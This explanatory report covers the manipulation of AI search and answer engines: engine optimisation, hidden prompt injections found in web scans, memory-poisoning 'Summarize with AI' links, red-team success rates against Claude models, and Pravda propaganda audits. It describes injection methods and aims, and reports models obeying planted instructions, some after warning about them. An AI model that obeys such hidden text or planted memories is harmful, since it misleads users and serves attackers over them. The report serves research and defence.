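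The attack also worked against well-known brands. Bing recommended the invented cameras 34.0% of the time without an attack and 59.4% with one, slightly more often than it recommended real cameras from companies such as Nikon and Fujifilm (57.9%). In the plugin tests, manipulated descriptions made a plugin up to 7.2 times as likely to be chosen as a comparable plugin.

Most of the search attacks hid commands in the page, but commands were not always necessary. In the plugin attacks, calling a news service the best on the internet had little effect, while wild accusations against its competitors worked without any instruction to the model. A filter that removes only commands would miss some attacks.

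The text does not have to be on the seller's own site. Text on an unrelated page could make Bing cite only one chosen news provider, although this worked at most 25% of the time. In 80% of the successful cases, the answer did not mention that page, so the provider could plausibly deny involvement.

The products and models have changed since 2024. The researchers notified the affected companies before publishing, and Microsoft said it was adding protections. The researchers' argument about incentives could apply to any system that is still vulnerable to such text.

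### Why all the sellers can lose

Nestaas and colleagues asked the search services to choose between four products and varied how many of the sellers manipulated their pages. Each seller did better by manipulating, whatever the others did. But when all of them did, each product received fewer recommendations than when none did. One reason is that Claude 3 Opus often declined to recommend anything when several pages were manipulated.

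This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off. The table shows a version with illustrative numbers, in which 100 people ask for advice and there are two sellers, A and B. Each cell gives the number of recommendations for A, then for B. The remaining people get no recommendation or one for another product.

| | B is honest | B manipulates |
|---|---|---|
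| **A is honest** | 40, 40 | 10, 60 |
| **A manipulates** | 60, 10 | 20, 20 |

Manipulating raises A's recommendations from 40 to 60 if B is honest, and from 10 to 20 if B also manipulates. A therefore gains by manipulating in either case, and so does B. If both do it, they get 20 each, when they could have had 40 each by staying honest. Users also lose, because 60 of them now get no recommendation for either product.

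Ordinary GEO is less destructive in this respect. When every seller adds true statistics, their shares of the answer still add up to 100%, so as a group they lose only the cost of the work.

Sellers who compete repeatedly have a reason not to manipulate. Suppose A and B compete every month, and each stays honest until the other manipulates, then manipulates for ever. If each values next month's recommendations at a fraction δ of this month's, lasting honesty is worth 40 / (1 − δ) and manipulating now is worth 60 + 20δ / (1 − δ). Honesty is worth at least as much when δ is at least 0.5, which would be true for most established companies. But this incentive depends on each seller noticing when the other manipulates, which is difficult if the manipulation is in hidden text or on an unrelated page.

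*Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) analyses a repeated game of this kind and concludes that capping the success rate of attacks does little to reduce the incentive to attack. The example above shows how this can happen. If each attack works only half the time and otherwise has no effect, a lone manipulator expects 50 recommendations instead of 60. But two manipulators now expect 32.5 each instead of 20, so the punishment for breaking the truce is also milder. The truce then holds only if δ is at least 0.57, which makes it slightly harder to keep, although the defence still protects users from some attacks.

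### Invented facts and "best of" lists

Germain, a BBC technology reporter, showed in February 2026 that changing an AI answer can require no technical skill. *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* describes how he spent 20 minutes publishing an invented claim that he could eat more hot dogs than any other technology journalist. ChatGPT and Google repeated the claim to people who asked. He told Scientific American that he had acted on a tip about how easy such manipulation was.

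The subject made the test easier, because presumably nobody else had ranked technology journalists by their appetite for hot dogs, so the engines had one page that answered the question and none that contradicted it. The result is weak evidence about questions that many reliable sites answer. But plenty of commercial questions, such as which company makes the best scheduling software for small boatyards, resemble Germain's. Martinez also cites experiments by Wan and others in which models given conflicting sources were influenced more by how directly a page answered the question than by signs of credibility such as scientific references.

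Companies can use the same approach by publishing a list of the best products in their field with their own at the top. Bonifield (2026), in *Google updates its spam rules to include attempts to ‘manipulate’ AI*, names such biased lists as one tactic in use. Chen and Koudas found that, at the same search rank, ChatGPT was much less likely to cite comparison pages than other pages. But a page can influence an answer without being cited, and appearing on other people's pages seems to matter a great deal for small companies. In a second set of questions, about software for architects and builders, ChatGPT's odds of naming a vendor were about 40 times as high when it cited a third-party page that named the vendor. Vendors therefore have good reason to seek or buy a place on someone else's list.

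### How many of the sources are selling something?

The engines differ greatly in how often they cite companies' own pages. Chen and Koudas's figures for the home internet questions are below.

| Engine | Pages cited per answer | Citations to providers' own sites |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2.0 | 64.3% |
| Gemini | 10.1 | 16.8% |
| Perplexity | 0.3 | 6.8% |

A high share can be reasonable, because a provider's own site is the best source for its prices and equipment, and many of the questions were about those. But it is a poor source on whether the provider is more reliable than its rivals. The figures cover one market, and the questions were written for a company that sells in it. Vendors' sites received about half of every engine's citations in the questions about building software. By contrast, Martinez describes earlier industry-supported research in which engines favoured independent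 coverage.

The company that runs an engine can also have a commercial interest. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, 2026) compared ordinary Google results with Gemini and AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its results, for 11,500 questions. The AI systems were more likely to retrieve content from sites that Google owns, while ordinary search was more likely to retrieve popular sites and those of governments and universities. This does not show that Google favours its own sites on purpose, because some of them, such as YouTube, hold explanations of a very wide range of topics.

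### Google's advice and spam rules

Google's position is that site owners need no special technique for AI. In May 2026 Google published a guide to appearing in AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational search, which advises owners to continue with ordinary SEO. A companion announcement from Google recommends "unique, non-commodity content". According to Search Engine Journal, the guide lists five tactics that owners can ignore:

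- files for AI systems, such as llms.txt
- splitting content into chunks
- rewriting pages specially for AI
- inauthentic mentions of a brand on other sites
- excessive attention to structured data

Chen and Koudas's results support the advice on structured data but fit less well with the idea that success in ordinary search carries over to AI. Of the pages Gemini cited, 93% were missing from Google's top 50 results, even for the searches Gemini wrote. Martinez reports that Kirsten and others found something similar for AI Overviews, where 53% of the cited domains were not in the ordinary top ten. Good SEO may still help in both places, but a site owner can't tell how well a page does in AI answers from its Google rank.

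Search Engine Journal adds that a tactic Google dismisses for its own search may still help with other companies' agents, such as the coding agents that read llms.txt files.

Google updated its spam policy on 15 May to mention manipulating AI responses. PPC Land (2026) reports that the change added no new rules and only clarified that the existing ones cover AI answers. A page that Google removes for breaking these rules can still reach ChatGPT's users through another index.

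### Where optimisation becomes manipulation

Every optimised page is an attempt to influence an answer, so a ban on "manipulating" answers must cover something narrower than influence. Martinez proposes four tests. The facts and their qualifications must remain true. Readers must be able to verify the statistics, reviews and references. The page must inform people instead of giving hidden commands to a model. It must also disclose its commercial purpose and treat competitors fairly.

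Many cases are easy to judge by these tests. The museum's paragraph about winter Mondays passes if the hours are right. Germain's page fails the first test, and a reference to a made-up survey fails the second.

Changes in style are harder to judge. In one example from Aggarwal and colleagues, a model rewrote a page about the Jacksonville Jaguars, an American football team that has never played in the Super Bowl. It made the tone more emphatic and called the team's four divisional titles an impressive feat. The page's visibility rose by 89.1%, although the rewrite added no substantial new information. Aggarwal and colleagues consider this legitimate, and it probably passes all four of Martinez's tests. But the page gained visibility at the expense of other sources without telling the person who asked anything more.

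Boasts raise a different problem. Nestaas and colleagues imagine a shop that says it sells "the best and cheapest smartphones" because people search for those words. Search engines have long encouraged site owners to use their customers' words. "Best" is partly a matter of opinion, but "cheapest" is a factual claim that an answer engine could check only by comparing prices across the market. Nestaas and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw a clear boundary here.

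A "best of" list might be honest if the company discloses on the page that it wrote the list and sells the product ranked first. But an answer engine could separate the ranking from that disclosure when it splits the page into chunks, as it can with Ally's advertisement, and the resulting answer would be misleading.

Answer engines could try to judge sources more carefully. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) gives a model instructions to assess how reliable each search result is before separately deciding whether to cite it. The model should leave out a suspicious source unless it can't support the answer without it. That exception could let through a page like Germain's, which was probably the only source on its subject. In such cases, it would be safer for the engine to say it had found only one page and couldn't confirm it.

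Martinez warns that stricter filters may penalise small publishers who describe their own products honestly, while looser ones favour companies that can produce pages in large numbers. The small museum may be the only source on its boatbuilding collection, and a filter that treats everything owners say about themselves as unreliable would leave the collection out of the answer.

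## Hidden instructions to AI readers on web pages

Some page authors write instructions for AI models, often in text that human visitors can't see, rather than publishing flattering claims as a company might and hoping a model will repeat them. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full statement of this problem. It used the name "indirect prompt injection" because the attacker leaves the text where the model's software will later fetch it, instead of sending it to the model directly.

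### Why a model may obey a page

A page's text enters the model's context alongside the company's instructions and the user's question. Special markers show where each part begins, and developers train the model to give retrieved text less authority. But the training makes this a strong tendency, not a fixed rule, and an instruction on a page can look much like the requests the model has learned to carry out.

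Databases have a similar weakness, but programmers can avoid it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs a customer's name as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. It has to process the page in the same way as the request to be able to use the page in its answer.

Suppose someone leaves a comment on the small museum's page, in white text on a white background, ordering AI readers to report that the museum has closed for good. A person sees a blank space. A simple extractor passes the comment to the model along with the opening hours, and the model has to identify it as a stranger's text rather than a request from the user.

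### Two scans of the public web

In *AI threats in the wild*, published by Google in April 2026, Brunner, Liu and Pande searched for hidden instructions in several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl's archive, each containing two to three billion pages. They looked for phrases typical of such instructions, had Google's Gemini model judge whether each match fit the page's subject, and reviewed the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, since articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases.

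The only figure Google published is a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not say how many injections it found, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also did not test whether models obeyed the injections.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched for 3,963 phrases across 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive. Two reviewers sorted the 27,860 matches, handling some near-identical cases in groups, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

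Those pages belong to only 285 hosts. Site operators wrote 81% of the injections, and most of the others were in material that third parties had posted, such as job advertisements. Users' comments, like the imagined one on the museum's page, accounted for 1.8%.

The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that catalogue machines connected to the internet, including servers that no page links to. This raised the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. The extra cases are weak evidence of how common injections are, because the researchers retrieved only responses that already matched their phrases.

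### What the authors of the text want

Khodayari and colleagues sorted all 15,387 injections by apparent aim. Some have more than one, so the rows overlap.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
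| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The researchers class disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the two mostly occur on the same sites. At least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must have injections of both kinds. A typical disruptive injection is an instruction to produce random numbers or endless repetition, which would be of little use to a criminal but might spoil the output of a program that copies the site. Much of the disruption category, the largest "offensive" one, therefore probably comes from site owners who want to keep scrapers away.

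Some employers try to spot applicants who let an AI agent apply for them by adding a line to the job advertisement that asks any AI to begin the application with a particular phrase. Others direct AI readers to a web address that only a program following the instruction would visit.

Self-promotion is rarer and very concentrated on a few hosts. More than a third of it consists of demands that AI systems cite the page, all from two hosts. Another 48 injections promote job candidates, and one of these tells the screening system to give its author full marks and take points off everyone else.

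Google found a similar mixture, including pranks that change an assistant's tone and requests that an assistant add useful context to its summary. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. A few authors attempted theft or told the agent to delete the user's files, but most of these attempts also seemed to be experiments or pranks. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

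### Hidden text and how long it lasts

About 87% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found are invisible to human visitors. Roughly half are in HTTP headers, lines of technical information that a server sends before the page and a browser does not display. Others are in HTML comments or structured data. People who put the text in the page itself usually hid it by matching its colour to the background, making the letters tiny or placing another element on top.

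Text hidden from people may not reach a model either. Headers are the most common hiding place but probably among the least effective, because ordinary extraction programs discard them.

Internet Archive copies suggest that many injections last. Of the archived pages, 93% already had one three months before the October 2025 snapshot, and 66% had one a year before. But the search began with pages that still contained an injection, so it missed pages whose owners had already removed one. When the researchers visited the live pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections in ordinary HTML elements were gone.

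### Why the counts differ

The number of cases depends on whether pages or hosts are counted. One wording, an instruction to write a story on a given subject, appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts, so it makes up an eighth of all cases by page and about a thousandth by host. Another, an instruction to repeat a fixed string endlessly, appears on almost as many hosts as pages, probably because about a thousand servers share the same configuration.

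The definition affects the measured rate even more. Chen and colleagues found phrases typical of instructions or promotion for AI readers on 1.6% of popular sites, while Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about one host in 87,000. Popularity does not explain the gap, since Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular sites. Nearly all of the injections they found tell the model to drop its current task. A company that politely asks assistants to describe it as a market leader would count only in Chen and colleagues' survey. Common Crawl's check of llms.txt files also used a narrow definition and found only four genuine cases of severe injection.

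Google's "malicious" category is even narrower because it covers only theft and destruction. The closest categories in the other scan, data theft and harmful computer commands, contain 170 of the 15,387 injections. Google also says it searched page content, so it may not have checked headers.

Both scans relied on known phrases and would miss an attack in unusual wording or inside an image. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes real pages with injections that were disguised or that scripts added later. Neither scan could find pages that a site shows only to particular AI systems. The true number is therefore higher than these counts, and the best-made attacks are probably the most likely to be missing.

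### Do models obey what is already there?

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 differently worded injections from the text they had found by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four forms, which made 5,200 runs, and the researchers read every answer.

| Form of the page | Model obeyed | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
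| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Many HTML runs failed because the page was too long for the model. Excluding those runs raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%, so the failures do not explain most of the gap. According to the researchers, the model can tell from the HTML that a passage is a comment or has invisible letters, while in plain text the same passage looks like part of the article.

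The 3.9% rate for plain text may understate the danger. Converting a page to plain text normally removes headers and comments, which probably removed some of the 100 injections before the model saw them. If so, the rate among the remaining injections was higher. The researchers did not test Markdown, which many agents now request. Markdown keeps headings and links but loses the style rules that make text invisible, so a converter that doesn't remove hidden text first could also pass hidden instructions to the model.

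Models with up to 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) obeyed the injected instruction in 4.2% of runs, and in 8% when given plain text. The two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, obeyed in 5 of 800 runs, or 0.6%, and pointed out the injection about a quarter of the time. In six of the 5,200 runs, a model warned about the instruction and followed it anyway.

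Since the only task was to write a summary, the test does not show whether an agent with access to email or files would have taken a harmful action. The text tested was also crude and mostly aimed at scrapers, and a skilled attacker would do better.

### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

An instruction in a page normally affects one conversation. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies can make the effect last by using the "Summarize with AI" buttons that some websites offer. The button is a link that opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source.

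Many assistants now have a memory feature that saves short notes about a user's preferences and adds them to the model's context in later conversations. Suppose a button on a travel blog has planted a note calling the blog an authority on museums. When the user asks a month later which museum to visit, the note is in the context, although the user has forgotten the blog. The note would remain even if the blog removed the button.

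When a link fills in an assistant's prompt, the text appears where users type their own requests, unlike a hidden comment in a page. Training a model to distrust web pages does not help much if the instruction appears to come from the user. A better defence would be for the assistant to ask the user before saving anything that came from a link.

Microsoft reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were all legitimate businesses, spread across more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products. Free software makes such buttons easy to add, and its promoters call it an "SEO growth hack for LLMs".

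Microsoft's evidence shows that companies are trying this, but not how well it works. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or how much later recommendations changed. Its examples of harm, such as a business that loses its reserves on cryptocurrency, are imaginary. Microsoft says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot, no longer occurs. Users can usually review their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise.

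### How well current models resist skilled attackers

Developers test their models against people or programs that keep improving their attacks, and these attacks are much harder to resist than the fixed text on most websites. The most detailed public figures are for Anthropic's models. The Decoder gives results for Claude Opus 4.5 on a test by the security firm Gray Swan, and Anthropic tested the same model as a browser agent. VentureBeat took its figures for Opus 4.6 from the model's February 2026 system card, which is the developer's report on its own safety tests. The results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from a later report in The Decoder.

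| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, 1 attempt | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, 10 attempts | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, 100 attempts | 63% |
| Opus 4.5 | Browser, model alone | 8.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | Browser, with improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, 1 attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
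| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |

A model's resistance to attacks can vary with the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but most attacks eventually succeeded when it operated a computer through the screen. Extra safeguards around the model helped a great deal in the browser test of Opus 4.5 but much less against 200 attempts on Opus 4.6.

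Newer models are clearly better at resisting prompt injection. Anthropic says this was where Opus 5 improved most in its tests of agents' safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, calls that model the company's most robust to date on an external injection test. Other developers' models were weaker when Opus 4.5 came out, with attacks succeeding as much as 92% of the time against models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1.

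No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the 129 scenarios, which is impressive but does not prove that the model is immune. If the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would still produce no successes at least one time in twenty. Real attackers also choose their methods after the developer has published its defences. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a technical problem "you 'solve' and move on". OpenAI likewise said in December 2025 that it may never have a complete solution.

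### A low rate over thousands of pages

Anthropic itself warned, when its browser agent's rate was near 1%, that this was still a meaningful risk. How much risk depends on the number of pages an agent reads. If it reads N pages, a share q of them contain an injection and the model obeys a share p of those, the expected number of successes is:

E = N × q × p

If injections are as common as in the Common Crawl scan (q = 1/124,000) and the model obeys them as often as the two closed models did (p = 0.006), then E is about 0.0005 for an agent that reads 10,000 ordinary pages for one large research task. That is one successful injection in every 2,000 such tasks, and most of those would only spoil a summary. Even if the scan missed nine injections out of ten, the rate would be one in 200.

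The result changes if attackers choose pages that agents are likely to read. Suppose a shopping agent reads 1,000 pages about loans or supplements, one page in a hundred contains a competent attack, and each attack works 1% of the time. E is now 0.1. If the attacks succeed independently, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000, or about 9.5%. A million people using the agent this way would suffer about 100,000 successful attacks. No scan has measured how common competent attacks are on such pages, so the one-in-a-hundred rate is only illustrative.

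Repeated attempts probably don't succeed or fail independently. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had been independent, a 4.7% success rate would have grown to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, which suggests that some targets resist almost every attempt while others fail after a few. Similarly, a model would probably tend to treat all copies of a text on the web alike, so if it obeys one, it may obey hundreds. Successes would then come in clusters, although their expected number would stay the same.

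Detectors such as BrowseSafe (2025), which was built for browser agents, can lower p by screening pages before the model reads them. But injections are so rare that even a good detector would raise mostly false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pages, it would flag about 1,240 of them for every injected page in a sample like Common Crawl's. Many of these would be articles about prompt injection, and blocking them all would make the agent less useful. An agent could instead respond to a flag by asking the user before it sends a message or spends money.

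Some security researchers argue that developers should assume the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, and enforce limits in the software around it. For example, an agent that reads unknown pages could run without access to the user's email, so a hidden instruction to forward messages would fail even if the model tried to follow it. Such limits are less useful against a seller who hides instructions to recommend a product, because the agent can follow them just by writing its answer.

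## The Pravda network and propaganda published for crawlers

Propagandists can try to influence AI answers by publishing false stories where crawlers will find them, even without hidden text or commands. The best-known suspected example is Pravda, a network of pro-Russian sites named after the Russian word for "truth". Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 as part of a larger group called Portal Kombat. Viginum identified the operator as TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

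The network's software copies articles from Russian state media and posts from pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, translates them, and publishes them on sites aimed at particular countries, languages or public figures. The network publishes no reporting of its own. *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the US non-profit American Sunlight Project, is the most detailed early description of the network and counted 97 distinct sites.

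Researchers estimated the network's output by counting the articles on ten randomly chosen sites over 48 hours. The average was 213 per site, which would make about 20,700 for the whole network. The published totals are slightly lower, at 20,273 articles every 48 hours and "more than 3.6 million" a year. The estimate is rough, because one Serbian-language site published more than half of the articles in the sample. It is probably too low, because the sample didn't include the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. The 3.6 million figure is a projection from counts made in January and February 2025, though others have since quoted it as the network's output for 2024.

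Few people read these articles. The network's US site had 955 visits in December 2024, and they lasted 29 seconds on average. The network's Telegram channels had a median of eight followers, and its working X accounts all followed one another.

### Documented facts and inferred purpose

The American Sunlight Project inferred that the network's main audience was probably not human. The sites had no search function, their pages often failed to scroll, and photos overlapped the text. A Chinese article misspelled BRICS, the group of countries, as "BRIKS", following the Russian spelling. Viginum had also found that the operators optimised the sites for search engines. The project coined the term "LLM grooming" for publishing large amounts of text so that language models will repeat its claims or worldview.

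It also suggested that the operators might want to fill the web with their stories so that people and other sites come across them, or to show people the same claim in several places, because repetition makes a claim easier to believe.

The evidence for grooming is suggestive but fairly weak. A low-budget automated operation might also produce broken pages with few readers if nobody checked the results. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and a large article count could serve that purpose too.

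The American Sunlight Project also bases its argument on timing, dating the network's creation to February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. But a footnote in the same report puts the founding in early 2022, and NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) puts it in April 2022, both before ChatGPT's release.

John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The Pravda network has spread some of his stories, but NewsGuard gives no evidence that he runs it. His remark is the clearest statement of intent. It shows that at least one propagandist had the idea, not that TigerWeb built the sites for that purpose.

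### Telling the two routes apart

A Pravda article could affect an answer through retrieval or training. Audits of chatbots that can search mainly test retrieval. If an answer links to a Pravda page, the chatbot's search almost certainly found that page. A false claim repeated without a link could have come from training, another site with the same story, or a hallucination.

Dates can sometimes rule out training as the source of a chatbot's claim. Pravda carried a story on 20 February 2025 that Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, and NewsGuard published chatbot answers repeating it early in March. Training a model takes much longer than that, so the chatbots must have found the story by searching.

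Turning search off isolates what a model has learned, but does not show which site it learned that from. To identify the site, researchers need to examine the training data, or find text the model can reproduce and trace it to a source.

### Why two audits disagreed

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. Alyukov and colleagues found a much lower rate a few weeks later.

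| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published March 2025 | 22 April 2025 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each in three wordings | 13 yes-or-no questions, each asked eight times per chatbot |
| Systems | 10 chatbots | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2 |
| Language | English in the published examples | English, from Britain and Switzerland |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
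| What counted as a failure | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | Confirming the claim |
| Failures | 33.6% | 5% |
| Answers linking to Pravda | 12.4% | 8% |

The two audits differ much more on how often chatbots repeated the network's claims than on how often they linked to it. The wording of the questions probably explains much of this. One of NewsGuard's three wordings was neutral, one assumed the claim was true, and one tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. When NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Trump's app Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots accepted the false premise. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, which makes "no" an easy answer.

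Different scoring rules widened the gap between the two audits' results, because an answer that repeated a claim with a warning could fail NewsGuard's test and pass the one by Alyukov and colleagues. NewsGuard also tested six chatbots that they did not. Five of the 13 questions in the later audit came from NewsGuard's report, so by April a chatbot searching for those claims could have found NewsGuard's corrections.

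Neither headline figure measures the network's influence very well. NewsGuard's 33.6% is about 151 answers that repeated a claim. Only 56 answers linked to Pravda, and some of those corrected the claim, so most of the repetitions had no visible link to the network. But two of the chatbots never cite sources, so their answers would not show a link even if they drew on the network.

In the later audit, the chatbots differed widely. Copilot linked to Pravda in 27% of its answers, accounting for 28 of the 34 answers with such links. Gemini never linked to the network but gave 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim.

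### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute their results to data voids, topics that few reliable pages cover. A chatbot that searches for such a topic may find only unreliable pages and use them.

Their questions ranged from familiar claims to very obscure ones. None of the 96 answers about broad, widely debunked claims, such as the claim that NATO forces fight in Ukraine, linked to Pravda. Links to Pravda appeared in 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions and in 20 of the 160 answers about details found only in Pravda's stories, such as the claim that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

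Alyukov and colleagues conclude that gaps in coverage, or data voids, caused the links rather than grooming, because successful grooming should have affected every kind of question. But a flood of pages would also succeed first where it had the least competition, so the pattern fits both explanations. Inventing an event also creates a data void, because reliable outlets rarely report that something did not happen. They argue that Pravda doesn't seem to target data voids, since it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not other media cover the subject. This is a reasonable point about intent, but a false answer misleads the user whether or not Pravda was targeting a void.

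Data voids also show how much an audit's result depends on its mix of questions. If a share v of the questions fall into voids, the overall failure rate is:

R = v × r₁ + (1 − v) × r₂

Here r₁ is the failure rate for questions in voids and r₂ is the rate for all others. Suppose a chatbot fails 30% of the time in voids and 1% of the time elsewhere. The same chatbot would have a failure rate of 30% in an audit made up entirely of void questions, 15.5% in an audit with an equal mix, and about 1.3% for a user whose questions fall into a void one time in a hundred.

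Alyukov and colleagues recommend more support for reliable journalism and research, which could fill some voids. News sites that block AI crawlers may have the opposite effect.

### Audits since 2025

The largest audit so far supports the lower estimates. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a system that wrote 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports about Ukraine, put them to five leading models, and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers to questions about Kremlin narratives matched those narratives, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. The models sometimes cited Pravda sites but cited reliable news far more often. The number of questions matters as much as the number of answers, because 450 answers about 15 claims reveal little about other claims.

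NewsGuard's more recent work also points to improvement. NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR tested AI chatbots with false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). The chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

Audits that focus on obscure claims still find that models repeat them at high rates. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index asked models about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a false or contested claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%.

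But GDI counted a claim as repeated even if the model attributed it and warned about it. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral sometimes stated the capture as fact and sometimes said there was no evidence for it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of its answers that repeated one, and Mistral did so in 48%. These are about 20% and 34% of all their answers, much lower than 70% but still serious for questions of this kind.

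A different Russian operation produced results between these extremes. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes an audit by Demos, a British think tank. Demos tested five models in English, French and German on 50 claims from a fake human rights organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner Group. Of the answers, 16.6% treated the claims favourably or as a legitimate part of the debate, and 52% rejected or debunked them. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without revealing that the organisation was under sanctions. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model that was never used in the public ChatGPT app.

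Some audits count citations instead of false answers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked four chatbots 300 questions in five languages, and nearly one in five answers cited Russian state-controlled outlets, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. A citation doesn't show that an answer was misleading, since one about Russia's demands in peace talks might reasonably cite a Russian source.

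Together, the audits suggest that current chatbots seldom repeat Kremlin claims in answer to ordinary questions, but can still do so when a question closely matches an obscure false story. How often real users ask such questions is unknown, because AI companies don't publish the necessary data.

Blocking known propaganda sites may help less than expected. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, they appeared in the search results for only one of 34 answers, down from 30. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 of the 34, and the sample was too small to show whether the list had any effect on agreement. NewsGuard had already warned that blocking might fall short because the network keeps adding domains and its stories also exist at their original sources.

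### Citations on Wikipedia

The network's claims can also reach AI systems through sites with better reputations. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst report finding Pravda domains cited in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the corrections that users add to posts on X. ChatGPT and Gemini also used material from the network without disclosing its links to Russia, even when their sources included reports that documented those links.

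Wikipedia is especially important because AI developers often train models on it and answer engines often retrieve it. A filter that blocks Pravda's domains does not remove a Wikipedia sentence based on a Pravda article. An extraction program might also drop the footnote, so the model would receive the claim without its source. DFRLab asked whether models might be affected but did not measure it.

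### Evidence from training data

Pravda's pages have entered at least one archive that developers use to train models. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found about 40,000 English-language articles from the network in Common Crawl's archive by November 2025, up from 37 articles a year earlier. The English site's robots.txt links to a sitemap of its articles, which makes them easy to collect, though many ordinary news sites do the same.

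Even if all 40,000 articles were in a single monthly crawl of about two billion pages, they would make up only one page in 50,000. They could still be a large share of the text about a place like Volnoye, and experiments show that a few hundred planted documents can affect a model. Deduplication should remove many of Pravda's word-for-word copies, but it would probably miss translations.

DFRLab thinks the articles will almost certainly skew future models' answers, but nobody has shown this yet. To test for memorised text, its researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, the opening of an article and checked whether it produced the rest. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so the test could provide little evidence about Pravda.

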